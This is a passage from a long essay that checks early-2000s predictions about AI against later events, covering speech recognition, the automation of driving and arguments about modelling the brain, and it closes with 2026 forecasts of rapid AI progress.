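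The amount of data changed too. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of speech from the web. Moore had called such quantities "fantastic". For 680,000 hours, the formula above gives an error rate of 5.0 per cent, which is close to what machines now achieve on radio speech. The match is partly luck, because about a third of Whisper's recordings involved languages other than English, and a recogniser from 2003 had too few parameters to keep improving with that much data. Still, Moore's line was a better guide than the conclusion drawn from it. Nobody had to record 70 lifetimes of speech, because people had already put the recordings and transcripts online for other reasons.

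### How the forecasts turned out

The respondents who thought recognisers would never give up n-grams and hidden Markov models were wrong. Their conclusion is *false*.

Human-level transcription is harder to judge. In 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations, with an error rate of 5.9 per cent for both. A few months later IBM tested human transcribers on the same recordings and found an error rate of 5.1 per cent. According to an article from AAAI, the main professional association for AI research, quick and thorough transcribers differ a good deal in accuracy, so "human parity" depends on which transcribers researchers choose.

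Machines are now close to people at transcribing clear speech. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a check of 600 clips from American radio. The machine's transcripts differed from a person's on 5.14 per cent of words, while two people working separately differed on 2.57 per cent. If each person caused half of the disagreement between the two, the machine made about three times as many mistakes as one person.

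Speech recognisers do worse on difficult recordings. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports an error rate of 32 per cent on speech from body-worn cameras, with street noise and people interrupting one another, though the test had only 484 words. According to *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025), when two people talk at once, a recogniser often transcribes only the louder one, whereas human transcribers typically get both. The recognisers in the PARLO study made more errors with people who had mild cognitive impairment than with healthy speakers, and still more with people who had dementia.

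The survey's statement did not specify a kind of recording, so the pessimists' conclusion is *partly true*. Their likely premise, that progress had been slow until then, was *true*. The median answer in 2003 was 2030, which may turn out to be about right.

Whether the claim about the telephone call held depends on its wording. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), participants judged spoken dialogues and knew that some of the voices might be artificial. They took real people for human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese, but they took every machine for human less than 50 per cent of the time, and the worst only 7 per cent. The sound of the voices seems to have been a large part of the problem, since artificial voices failed even when they read scripts that closely resembled real conversations. Participants who knew AI well were right 79 per cent of the time and those who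 knew it least 64 per cent, so fewer machines may pass as human as the public gains experience.

Moore's statement was easier to satisfy in one respect, because it involved a person with no reason to be suspicious, on a telephone line that hides some of the detail in a voice. It also required only that such a call be "possible". By that standard, the third of respondents who wrote "never" in 2003 are almost certainly wrong. If the machine has to fool most people who are listening for one, those respondents are right so far. This conclusion is also *partly true*.

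The pessimists did better on adoption. Kurzweil had expected people to dictate most text by 2009. That year, 56 per cent of respondents said this would never happen, and most people still type. The median predicted date for booking flights by voice kept moving later, from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth. By the fourth survey, recognition had improved a lot, but travellers had got used to booking on websites. Respondents could also miss things that had already happened. In 2009 they expected most new PCs to include dictation by 2015, although Microsoft had built it into Windows Vista, which came with most new home PCs from 2007.

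Outsiders made the argument from slow progress more bluntly. In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner published an article declaring speech recognition dead. It said that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001", according to Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead*. A passage quoted in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* adds that more data and computing power had made no difference. Mark Bahner objected in a 2010 comment on Econlib that the curve in Fortner's chart looked flat because the underlying test had ended in 2002. Fortner had mistaken the end of the measurements for the end of progress. In the same year, according to Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?*, the journalist Matt Thompson predicted that automatic transcription would soon become "fast, free, and decent", and for clear recordings he was right.

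### Forecasts for AI as a whole

In July 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College to celebrate fifty years since the summer project that gave AI its name. Participants answered a poll on when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", a phrase that echoes the project's original proposal. AI Impacts, a group that collects AI forecasts, reports in its *AI@50 Survey* that 41 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent "never".

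These figures are often presented as the opinion of AI experts, but they may not be. Nobody knows how many people voted, many of them were probably students, and the phrase "every aspect" may have led some to think of consciousness. Both answers are true so far, but the first cannot be settled until machines do everything or 2056 arrives. The poll did not record any reasons, but in the same year Kassan compared AI's first fifty years with aviation's and said why AI's record was discouraging.

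In a 2008 statement for IEEE Spectrum, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". Pinker argued that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, citing the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars that people had promised in Pinker's childhood, and added that processing power is not "pixie dust". Pinker is often quoted as another pessimist who judged AI by its slow past progress, but this argument had nothing to do with the pace of AI.

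The premise is *true*. Even the network that won the 2012 image contest needed a suitable design and a million labelled photographs as well as fast graphics cards. The conclusion is *true so far*, since nothing worth calling a singularity has happened. But a list of failed inventions is a weak reason to dismiss another one, because at least as many have succeeded.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had once worked as an AI researcher, turned slow progress into a number. Hanson began asking in 2012, so the result is too late to count as a mid-2000s claim, but it shows the reasoning clearly. The question went to people who had spent at least twenty years in some branch of AI: how far had it come in that time, as a share of the distance to human ability? In Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, most answers are between 5 and 10 per cent. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years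 and keeps up the same speed, the time remaining is

*T* ÷ *f* − *T*

With *T* = 20, the calculation gives 380 years for 5 per cent and 180 years for 10 per cent. Hanson concluded more cautiously that there was "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the calculation to about fifteen answers collected up to 2017 and got a median of 372 years from 2020.

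Extrapolating from past progress went badly wrong for language. Claire Cardie, who works on language processing by computer, estimated 20 per cent in 2013, which implies another 80 years at the same pace. Henry Kautz estimated 10 per cent in 2016, which implies another 180. Within ten years of both estimates, language models could summarise, translate and answer questions about almost any text, often better than most people. In robotics, by contrast, Aaron Dollar's estimate of under 1 per cent for grasping objects still looks like a reasonable description of how hard the problem was.

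Hanson anticipated the objection that progress might be speeding up, and asked about that too. Few respondents had noticed any acceleration before 2014. But they could only report acceleration that had already started, and in most of these fields it hadn't.

Estimates also varied with the respondents' experience. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 107 machine learning researchers a similar question, without requiring twenty years' experience, and the same formula gave a median of 36 years from 2020. The median was 142 years for the eight people with at least twenty years in their field and 24 for those with less than ten. Suppose a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in twenty years and another 15 per cent in the next five. A 25-year veteran has seen 20 per cent and, by Hanson's formula, expects to wait another 100 years. Someone who arrived five years ago has seen the field cover 15 of the remaining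 95 points and expects to wait about 27 years. Both accurately report what they saw, but the veteran's average includes two decades of progress with a method that people no longer use.

### When the inference holds

The argument from slow progress extends a past trend into the future. That works if researchers keep using the same method and if inputs such as data, computing power and people keep growing at the same rate. Moore's calculation illustrates both conditions. The slope of his line came from one family of recognisers, and the point where it reached zero looked unreachable only because nobody expected to have a million hours of speech. Within twenty years both the method and the amount of data had changed.

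The growth in data was easier to foresee than the new method. Moore noted that researchers were already moving from 50 to 500 to 5,000 hours, and 680,000 hours is only a little over two more tenfold steps. The web was expanding quickly and computing was getting cheaper. But few people in 2003 had a good reason to bet on deep networks in particular, and a sceptic could fairly reply that expecting some unspecified invention is not a forecast.

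The optimists extrapolated no better. In *Singular Simplicity*, published in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum as Pinker's contribution, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) attacked them for extending curves without asking what might stop them. One example was the claim that people would send thoughts to a computer as fast as speech by 2020, because the rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took great concentration, which was a sound objection to the method of the day. But in 2023 two teams reported implants that instead decoded attempts to speak, letting paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, nearly half the speed of conversation. Nordmann's own case also rested partly on the pace of invention, since it began with a grandmother who had lived through more important inventions than her grandson.

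The best defence of the argument from slow progress is its record before it failed. In 1997 the typical speech researcher expected six of the twelve statements to come true by 2010, among them voice control in most cars and automatic subtitles on television. In 2009 the typical researcher still put all six between 2015 and 2022. Someone who had told the experts in 1997 that all six would take longer than they expected would have been right about at least five, with dictation on PCs the possible exception. The same objection would have been right about Kurzweil's forecast of telephones that translate between languages in the 2000s and Lenat's forecast of human-level knowledge from Cyc by 2001.

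In 2003, it was sensible to expect the next few years to look like the last few. The mistake was to extend that expectation to centuries, or forever. A forecaster who says "not in the next six years" and repeats it every six years will be right each time except the last. The forecaster can't tell from past successes when that last time has come, and has to look instead at how the AI method and its inputs are changing.

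### Arguing from pace in 2026

Forecasters still reason from the pace of progress, which is now fast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

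The main evidence comes from mathematics. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research because much of that work consists of well-defined problems where persistence and wide knowledge help. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

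Patel extends the trend line and also argues that it should get steeper, because AI has itself become one of the inputs to AI progress. After three months inside Anthropic, the evaluation group METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI. The step from mathematics to everything else is less secure. One reader who uses AI at work every day wrote that they saw nothing of the kind there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that today's models lack some basic abilities to learn, and that this makes them less productive.

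In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest in the debate, puts the same chance above 50 per cent. If AI does the research while the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, an intelligence explosion would require better AI to get far more out of the same resources, and to keep doing so through many tenfold improvements. Erdil doesn't argue that progress has been slow, but doesn't think there is enough evidence that this would happen.

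Moore asked a similar question in 2003 about how much a better method could get out of a limited supply of speech. Speech recognisers eventually improved through better methods and more data together, so their history doesn't show how far a better method could have gone alone. The two guests, Kokotajlo and Erdil, also made predictions that people can check soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

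## Did skills that nobody can write down as rules stay out of reach?

Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, unlike the speech researchers, gave a reason for their prediction as well, and it did not depend on how fast AI was advancing. They argued that computers follow rules and that a programmer can't write down a rule nobody can state, so tasks that people do by such rules should stay with people. This *argument from unwritten rules* later shaped how economists and bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund thought about automation.

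### Routine and nonroutine work

Levy and Murnane had developed the argument with David Autor the year before their book came out. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane 2003) divided jobs into tasks and called a task *routine* if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine. A task is *nonroutine* if people don't understand its rules well enough to write them as computer code. The paper's nonroutine examples include ordinary tasks such as driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque.

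They took the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi also used the example of a driver, whose skill no schooling in the theory of the motor car can replace. Polanyi was describing human knowledge, and the economists turned the remark into a limit on machines. Crossing their distinction with the older one between mental and manual work gave four kinds of task:

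| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace many workers | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace many workers | Cleaning, truck driving: computers have little effect |

A short formula expressed the economic side of the argument:

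*Q* = (*L*ᵣ + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ × *L*ₙᵝ

*Q* is output, *L*ᵣ is routine labour, *L*ₙ is nonroutine labour, *C* is computing power, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because *C* is added to *L*ᵣ, a computer can replace a routine worker outright. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so it becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper. Suppose β is ½ and the economy has 100 units of each kind of labour and no computers, so output is 100. If firms add 300 units of computing, output rises to 200, and an extra unit of nonroutine labour adds twice as much as before. The formula doesn't allow computers to do nonroutine work, so representing a driverless taxi would require adding *C* to *L*ₙ as well.

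The economists tested the model on American jobs from 1960 to 1998, using government descriptions of each occupation. On a scale that set the 1960 average at 50, nonroutine tasks such as managing and persuading had risen to 62 by 1998, while routine mental tasks had fallen to 44. The shift was strongest in the industries that adopted computers fastest. This is good evidence about how computers had changed work by 1998, but not about what would happen once computers no longer needed people to write their rules.

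One of the two everyday examples was already out of date. Since the mid-1990s, banks had been using Yann LeCun's neural networks to read the amounts on cheques, with people checking the doubtful ones. Autor and colleagues described pattern-recognising software such as neural networks as under development and said it had played little part in the computer revolution so far. That was a reasonable description of the economy, but they put the most important exception to their argument in a footnote.

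### The left turn

Driving has a larger part in Levy and Murnane's book. A passage quoted in the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* describes a driver in America turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver sees and hears cars, traffic lights, shopfronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman, and must judge where each thing is, how big it is and whether it is likely to be a hazard. Levy and Murnane called it "at present enormously difficult" to put this knowledge into software, except for highly structured situations. They concluded that computers "cannot easily substitute" for people in jobs like driving.

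The words "at present" and "easily" qualify the claim, and the 2003 paper has similar hedges. The passage is correct as a description of 2004. But the book was about which skills would keep their value in the next job market, and readers could only use it for that if the limit lasted. So it seems fair to treat the passage as a forecast, though a less confident one than later writers made it out to be.

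### Where the argument breaks

If computers follow explicit rules and drivers can't state their rules, then drivers can't dictate a driving program. The conclusion that nobody can make such a program also requires the assumption that a computer's rules have to come from a person who knows them. The argument's authors mostly left that assumption unstated.

They don't, and a small invented example is enough to see why. Suppose a researcher films a junction and notes, for each driver waiting to turn left, how many seconds remain before the next oncoming car arrives and whether the driver goes. A computer can then fit a formula to these records:

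chance of turning = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* × gap))

It keeps adjusting *a* and *b* until the formula gives a high chance of going where drivers went and a low chance where they waited. Suppose it settles on *a* = −6.75 and *b* = 1.5. Then a driver goes about one time in ten when the gap is three seconds, half the time when it is four and a half, and about nine times in ten when it is six. None of the drivers could have stated those values of *a* and *b*, and the researcher, who wrote only the instructions for finding them, didn't know them either.

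The result is an explicit rule, which the economists said a computer needs. A neural network trained on driving is also explicit, since every multiplication is fixed, but it has millions of parameters where this formula has two. Rules learned this way are limited by the examples they come from. If the researcher never filmed a fire engine coming through a red light, the formula will treat it like any other car.

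Susskind, an economist at Oxford, thinks that Autor's later account, in which machines infer people's unstated rules, still keeps too much of the original theory. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (Susskind, 2018) argues that many machines find rules quite unlike ours. For instance, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly with a move on the fifth line from the edge of the board, which generations of players had considered a mistake. On this view, a task is within reach if there is any procedure that would let a machine do it, and it hardly matters whether people can explain how they do it themselves.

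That is right, but the 2003 paper already made part of this point. In another footnote, Autor and colleagues warned against assuming that a machine must copy everything a worker does, and pointed out that cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature. Susskind's theory also gives less guidance than the one it replaces, because a task is "routinisable" under it if someone can compose a routine that lets a machine do the task, which is hard to know until someone has.

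### What a driverless car learns and what people write

Driving uses both kinds of rule. *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020) describes the main parts of a driving system as working in sequence many times a second.

The car first has to sense what is around it. Most systems combine cameras and radar with *lidar*, which times pulses of laser light. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away, in daylight or in the dark. Neural networks trained on scenes that people labelled then sort the measurements into categories such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Programmers had never managed to do this sorting with written rules, and it improved for the same reasons as the recognition of cats and dogs.

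Next, the computer estimates the car's position using a detailed three-dimensional map, which engineers build beforehand by driving the streets. It calculates what the sensors should detect from a given spot, compares this with what they do detect, and uses the difference to correct its estimate, often to within a few centimetres. People do much of the mapping by hand and have to keep the map up to date.

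Then it predicts what everyone else will do. Recorded driving is well suited to training this part because nobody has to label it. A network can predict from one moment of a recording what an oncoming car will do in the next five seconds, then check the prediction against what the car did. Over millions of examples, it learns signs that drivers use without noticing, such as a slight drift towards a turning lane.

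Finally, the system chooses a path and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes. For many years, people wrote most of this step by hand. A typical planner generates possible paths and penalizes each one for danger, discomfort and delay. Suppose an engineer decides that a crash is as bad as 100,000 seconds of delay. If waiting for the next gap would take eight seconds, turning now is worth it only if the chance of a crash, based on a trained network's prediction, is below 8 in 100,000.

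The share of driving software written by hand has since shrunk. In 2024 Tesla announced that a single neural network trained on video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code in its driver-assistance software. The software still needed a driver to supervise it.

The maps show the kerbs and the traffic lights but not the oncoming cars or the policeman that made the left turn hard, so they only partly support a defence of Levy and Murnane. The book did make an exception for highly structured situations, and a street is more structured once engineers have measured it to the centimetre. The 2003 paper also cites the economist Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility.

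### From the desert to paid rides

In March of 2004, the year the book appeared, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless cars. It held two more in the next three years.

| Race | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | None of 15 finished; the best car got a little over 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 5 of 23 finished; Stanford University's car won in just under 7 hours |
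| November 2007 | About 60 miles in a mock town, with other traffic | 6 of 11 finished; Carnegie Mellon University's car won |

The first race made the pessimists look right. By the second, only nineteen months later, Stanford's car had learned partly from human driving. A person drove it across rough ground, and the computer adjusted its obstacle detector to treat whatever the wheels had passed over as safe. The qualifying rounds for the third race included a left turn across traffic driven by people. Some of the robots managed it, three years after Levy and Murnane had chosen that manoeuvre as their example.

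The course was still closed and the speeds low, and much of the winning car's behaviour came from hand-written rules. Susskind dates the failure of the economists' claim to the "type of driverless car" that appeared in 2005. That is too early, because the 2005 winner drove in a desert with no traffic, and nobody would have let it drive in a city.

Google hired several of the leading competitors and made its project public in October 2010. According to *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, the company's founders first asked the team for 100,000 miles on public roads, which took less than a year. They also set ten 100-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay Area and disqualified any run if the person at the wheel touched the controls. The team took a year and a half to complete all ten. Yet Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, estimated that without supervision the car would go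 only about 50,000 miles on freeways before making a major mistake. Its lasers also had trouble with wet, shiny roads.

It took most of a decade to get from ten perfect runs to a car with no driver. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin promised the cars to ordinary people within five years. The next year, Leonard and colleagues recount, a test driver fell asleep for 27 minutes in a car going 60 miles an hour. The company concluded that people could not reliably supervise a car that nearly always drove well, and set out to build one that needed no supervision. In October 2020 the project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, sixteen years after the book.

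Leonard and colleagues, writing just before that opening, expected driverless cars to stay within limited regions and climates for at least another decade. Arizona is sunny and dry, and a network trained in one kind of place can fail in another. Their forecast has held up well so far, although the regions have become large. In autumn 2025, Baidu reported a peak of 250,000 driverless rides in one week in China. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

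The safety figures are good. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and found 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims over 25.3 million miles. It counted nine for property damage and two for injury, compared with the 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo took part in both studies, but American regulators require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the count. Neither study covers enough driving to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so even an average human driver would probably have had none in 57 million.

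Rare situations remain a weakness for self-driving cars. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. The software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and too many requests arrived at once.

Trucks, which Levy and Murnane also wrote about, are further behind. A well-publicised delivery of 50,000 cans of beer in Colorado in 2016 involved a safety driver, four police cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks, according to *RoboTruckers*, a draft book chapter on automation in trucking. In spring 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, though the computer kept driving.

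### How the claim scores

Levy and Murnane were right that people can't state the rules by which they drive, and programmers who tried to write such rules got only as far as a closed course. But it didn't follow that driving would stay out of reach of computers. Since 2020, cars with nobody at the wheel have carried paying passengers through ordinary traffic, including through left turns. These cars operate only in certain places, but Levy and Murnane's example was one driver at one busy junction, so meeting it didn't require a car that could drive anywhere.

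The claim was better career advice than its score suggests. Someone who became a truck driver in 2004 had at least twenty years of work ahead, and the job involves more than driving. *RoboTruckers* lists two safety inspections a day, repairs, securing the load, paperwork and hours of inching forward in a queue for a delivery bay. Cleaning, which the economists put in the same part of their table as truck driving, has been automated even less.

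The forecast did worst on the skills that the economists considered most secure. In 2003 they wrote that very few computer technologies could draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. Language models now do all of these, and also draft legal documents and suggest diagnoses. The conclusion is therefore also *false*, as a claim about capability, for what Levy and Murnane called expert thinking and complex communication. This doesn't settle whether lawyers and doctors will lose work, and the economists may still be right that computers will make them more productive.

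### How the economists changed their minds

The revision began before driverless taxis were in service. In 2011 Autor and Daron Acemoglu published a model in which machines could take over tasks of any kind. Frank Levy also changed his view. In 2016 he and the legal scholar Dana Remus described how a program could predict a judge's decisions from the features of past cases. They wrote that the judge might not experience those decisions as routine, but the program turned the judge's unspoken method into an explicit formula.

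Autor gave up the old boundary more slowly. As late as 2015 he said that computers could not readily identify a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and Susskind notes that an app for it came out the same year. Another of Susskind's counterexamples is weaker. Autor and another economist, David Dorn, had said that waiting tables was hard to automate, and Susskind answers that two restaurant chains then ordered 100,000 tablets that let customers choose their food and pay. But the tablets moved only that part of the waiter's work to the customer, and someone still had to carry the plates.

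By 2024 Autor was describing AI as almost the reverse of earlier computing. Older programs followed stated rules perfectly but could do nothing without them, while the new ones pick up unstated skills readily but are less reliable with facts, numbers and rules. Driverless cars may be an example. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped buses about twenty times, breaking a rule that any learner driver can state, though the fault could have been in hand-written code.

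## Did machines need a faithful model of the brain before they could learn?

Levy and Murnane thought a computer had to get its rules from a person. Peter Kassan, writing in *Skeptic* in 2006, thought a neural network needed an accurate model of the brain, which was even harder to supply. This *argument from the brain* is that brains work in ways computers do not, so computers must copy those ways before they can match what brains do.

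Kassan was answering Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot pocket computer, who had founded a company in 2005 to reach human-level intelligence through neuroscience. Hawkins wanted to give a machine artificial senses and let it learn a model of its world. Kassan replied that neuroscience had no theory to build from. In thirty years, estimates of the number of neurons in a brain had risen from 3–10 billion to 100 billion. *The Emperor Still Has No Brain* (2006), a post on a programming blog, said that Kassan simplified a bit but that his main points were good.

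### Six hundred billion times more complicated

Kassan's main calculation concerns the cerebral cortex, the part of the brain most closely tied to intelligence. By his figures it has 30 billion neurons and a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between them. Synapses vary a great deal, and Kassan estimated that it takes at least 10,000 numbers to describe one. A connection in an artificial network takes one number, its weight, and Kassan allowed such a network at most 17 million connections:

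(10¹⁵ synapses × 10⁴ numbers) ÷ 17 million ≈ 600 billion

He concluded that the cortex was at least 600 billion times more complicated than any neural network yet devised.

The figure of 17 million is wrong. Kassan imagined three layers of 64 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer and the output units also connected to one another. That makes 64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 63 = 12,224 connections. He seems to have multiplied where he should have added, since 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 is 16,777,216. Multiplying gives roughly the number of routes through the network, not the number of connections. The mistake weakened his case, because the correct number makes the cortex about 800 trillion times more complicated than the network.

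Kassan's limit of 64 inputs was also too low. Many networks of the time were that small, but he presented their size as a ceiling. According to the notes in Skeptic, he based this limit on one example, a 1999 page on NASA's website. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) had already described a network that was reading several million cheques a day. The paper's digit-reading network, LeNet-5, took images of 32 by 32 points, or 1,024 inputs. In a talk on 16 August 2006, nine days before the Skeptics Society posted Kassan's essay online, LeCun (2006) showed results from a network with about 18,000 inputs. It had learned from 291,600 pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds and got 7.8 per cent of new ones wrong, compared with 43.3 per cent for a support-vector machine.

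The table repeats his calculation for larger networks. The last one, Kimi K3, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot and has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), Moonshot said when it released the model in July 2026 that no larger one was available for public download. The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models.

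| Network | Numbers in the network | How many times more complicated the cortex is, by Kassan's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kassan's example, as he counted it | 17 million | 600 billion |
| The same example, counted correctly | 12,224 | 800 trillion |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | 60,000 | 170 trillion |
| Winner of the 2012 image contest | 60 million | 170 billion |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 3.6 million |

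### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio rises from 3.6 million to nearly 100 million if one counts only the parameters in use. Kimi K3 is divided into many blocks and uses a few of them for each piece of text, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to NVIDIA.

Yet the model fluently uses ordinary language, which Kassan called an insurmountable barrier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an astrophysics task in which the model checked more than twenty papers against one another, found inconsistencies in the published formulas and wrote over 3,000 lines of code to reproduce a known result. The task took about two hours, and the company estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks. Kassan's measure therefore doesn't predict what a machine can do.

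The first problem is the figure of 10,000 numbers per synapse. Kassan got it by asking two neuroscientists, one of whom told him that between five and twenty thousand large molecules take part in the structure and function of each synapse. Copying a synapse molecule by molecule might require a number for each, but it doesn't follow that every molecule affects what a person can learn or say.

The neuroscientists Aamodt and Wang used a far lower figure in their 2009 column. Wang's laboratory had found that a synapse's strength flips between a high and a low state, like a single binary digit, or bit. Because synapses also form and break, Aamodt and Wang guessed that each could store more than that, a byte, or eight bits. That gives the whole brain a million gigabytes, or a petabyte. Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's parameters with four bits each, so the whole model takes up roughly 1,400 gigabytes,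 about 700 times less than this estimate for the brain.

Nobody knows which count is right. A Moonshot representative quoted in *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026) also made a comparison as loose as Kassan's, likening parameters to the connections in a brain as a reason to expect models with more parameters to be more capable.

The developers of language models did not need a faithful model of the brain. Kassan was right, though, that the brain was too complicated to model. In 2010, modellers could still handle only a few thousand neurons (Sejnowski, 2010), and nobody has built a faithful working model of a human cortex since.

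### The gigawatt brain

Aamodt and Wang accepted that a computer the size of a brain might hold a petabyte by 2025 or 2030, but they objected that it would need too much electricity. A human brain uses about 12 watts. They wrote that by 2025 the memory of an artificial brain would use nearly a gigawatt, as much as Washington, D.C., and would be far too costly to run.

They didn't show how they got the gigawatt, and it was much too high. A large hard disk in 2025 held about 30 terabytes and drew around ten watts, so a petabyte needed 34 disks and about 340 watts. Disks are too slow for a neural network, but AI chips come with faster memory. A leading chip that year held roughly 190 gigabytes and drew about a kilowatt, including the power for its calculations. A petabyte would take about 5,300 chips and a little over five megawatts, less than a hundredth of the forecast.

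The comparison with the brain has held up better. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 chips, which at a kilowatt each would draw more than 5,000 times as much power as a brain. Such a cluster serves many people at once, so the gap is smaller for any one conversation. Moonshot charges 15 dollars for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, enough text for several novels. High power consumption hasn't deterred companies. Since 2025, several have been building data centres that draw a gigawatt or more.

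The premise that the memory alone would need nearly a gigawatt is *false*. The conclusion that machines were unlikely to out-think people within a few decades is *partly true* so far. As Patel reported, an AI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in autumn 2026, but machines don't yet out-think people at everything, and the few decades haven't passed.

Aamodt and Wang also thought engineers could learn from the brain's shortcuts, and remarked that even the most advanced computers had trouble telling a dog from a cat. But their account of the brain gives a reason not to copy it too closely. They wrote that evolution had to keep adapting old parts to new uses, whereas an engineer with enough time would have started over. A colleague they cited compared evolution's process to building a modern car by adding parts to a 1925 Model T while its engine runs. If that is right, some of the brain's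 complexity comes from its history, and a machine can do without it.

### A thousand trillion lines of code

Kassan next estimated how much code a simulation of the cortex would need. At one line per synapse, the program would have a thousand trillion lines, 25 million times as many as Microsoft Windows, which he put at 40 million. Industry figures in his notes suggest that about two in three software projects fail at 12.5 million lines. The industry also saw at least one error in every 50 lines or so, a rate that would give the simulation 20 trillion errors. Kassan put the chance of completing such a project at "effectively zero".

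He acknowledged that the program might conceivably be quite simple, with all the complexity in the data for each neuron and synapse, but he dismissed this objection, writing that "the distinction between the program and the data is unimportant".

Software projects fail as they grow because people have to write each line and keep track of how it affects the others. A neural network's weights are set by training, so nobody has to write them. As LeCun and colleagues describe it, the first layer of LeNet-5 has six filters, each with 25 weights and an offset, which makes 156 numbers. The network applies each filter at 784 positions in the image, giving 122,304 connections. Every connection uses the same multiply-and-add operation, so a few lines of code can compute them all. Kimi K3 has about 47 million times as many parameters as LeNet-5 and certainly needs more code, but not 47 million times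 as much.

The brain's wiring may also need only a short description. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, used the example of the optic nerve, whose fibres have to reach the right places in the brain. Chemical gradients can guide neighbouring fibres to neighbouring places, so an embryo doesn't need a list of destinations. This arrangement also suits vision, since neighbouring points in a scene usually belong together. Bengio and LeCun hoped that whatever a learning machine needs in advance could be described just as briefly.

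Kassan's argument about computing power has the same weakness. He argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would not help because it does not apply to software. His example was that personal computers had become about a hundred thousand times more powerful in 25 years, but word processors had not. That is true of word processors, but a learning program can use extra power to train a larger network on more examples. The winner of the 2012 image contest was the same kind of network as LeNet-5, with a thousand times as many parameters. Kassan also wrote that researchers wouldn't know what to do with even unlimited computing power because "there aren't any programs", but banks were already using such a program.

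### Could anyone train a deep network?

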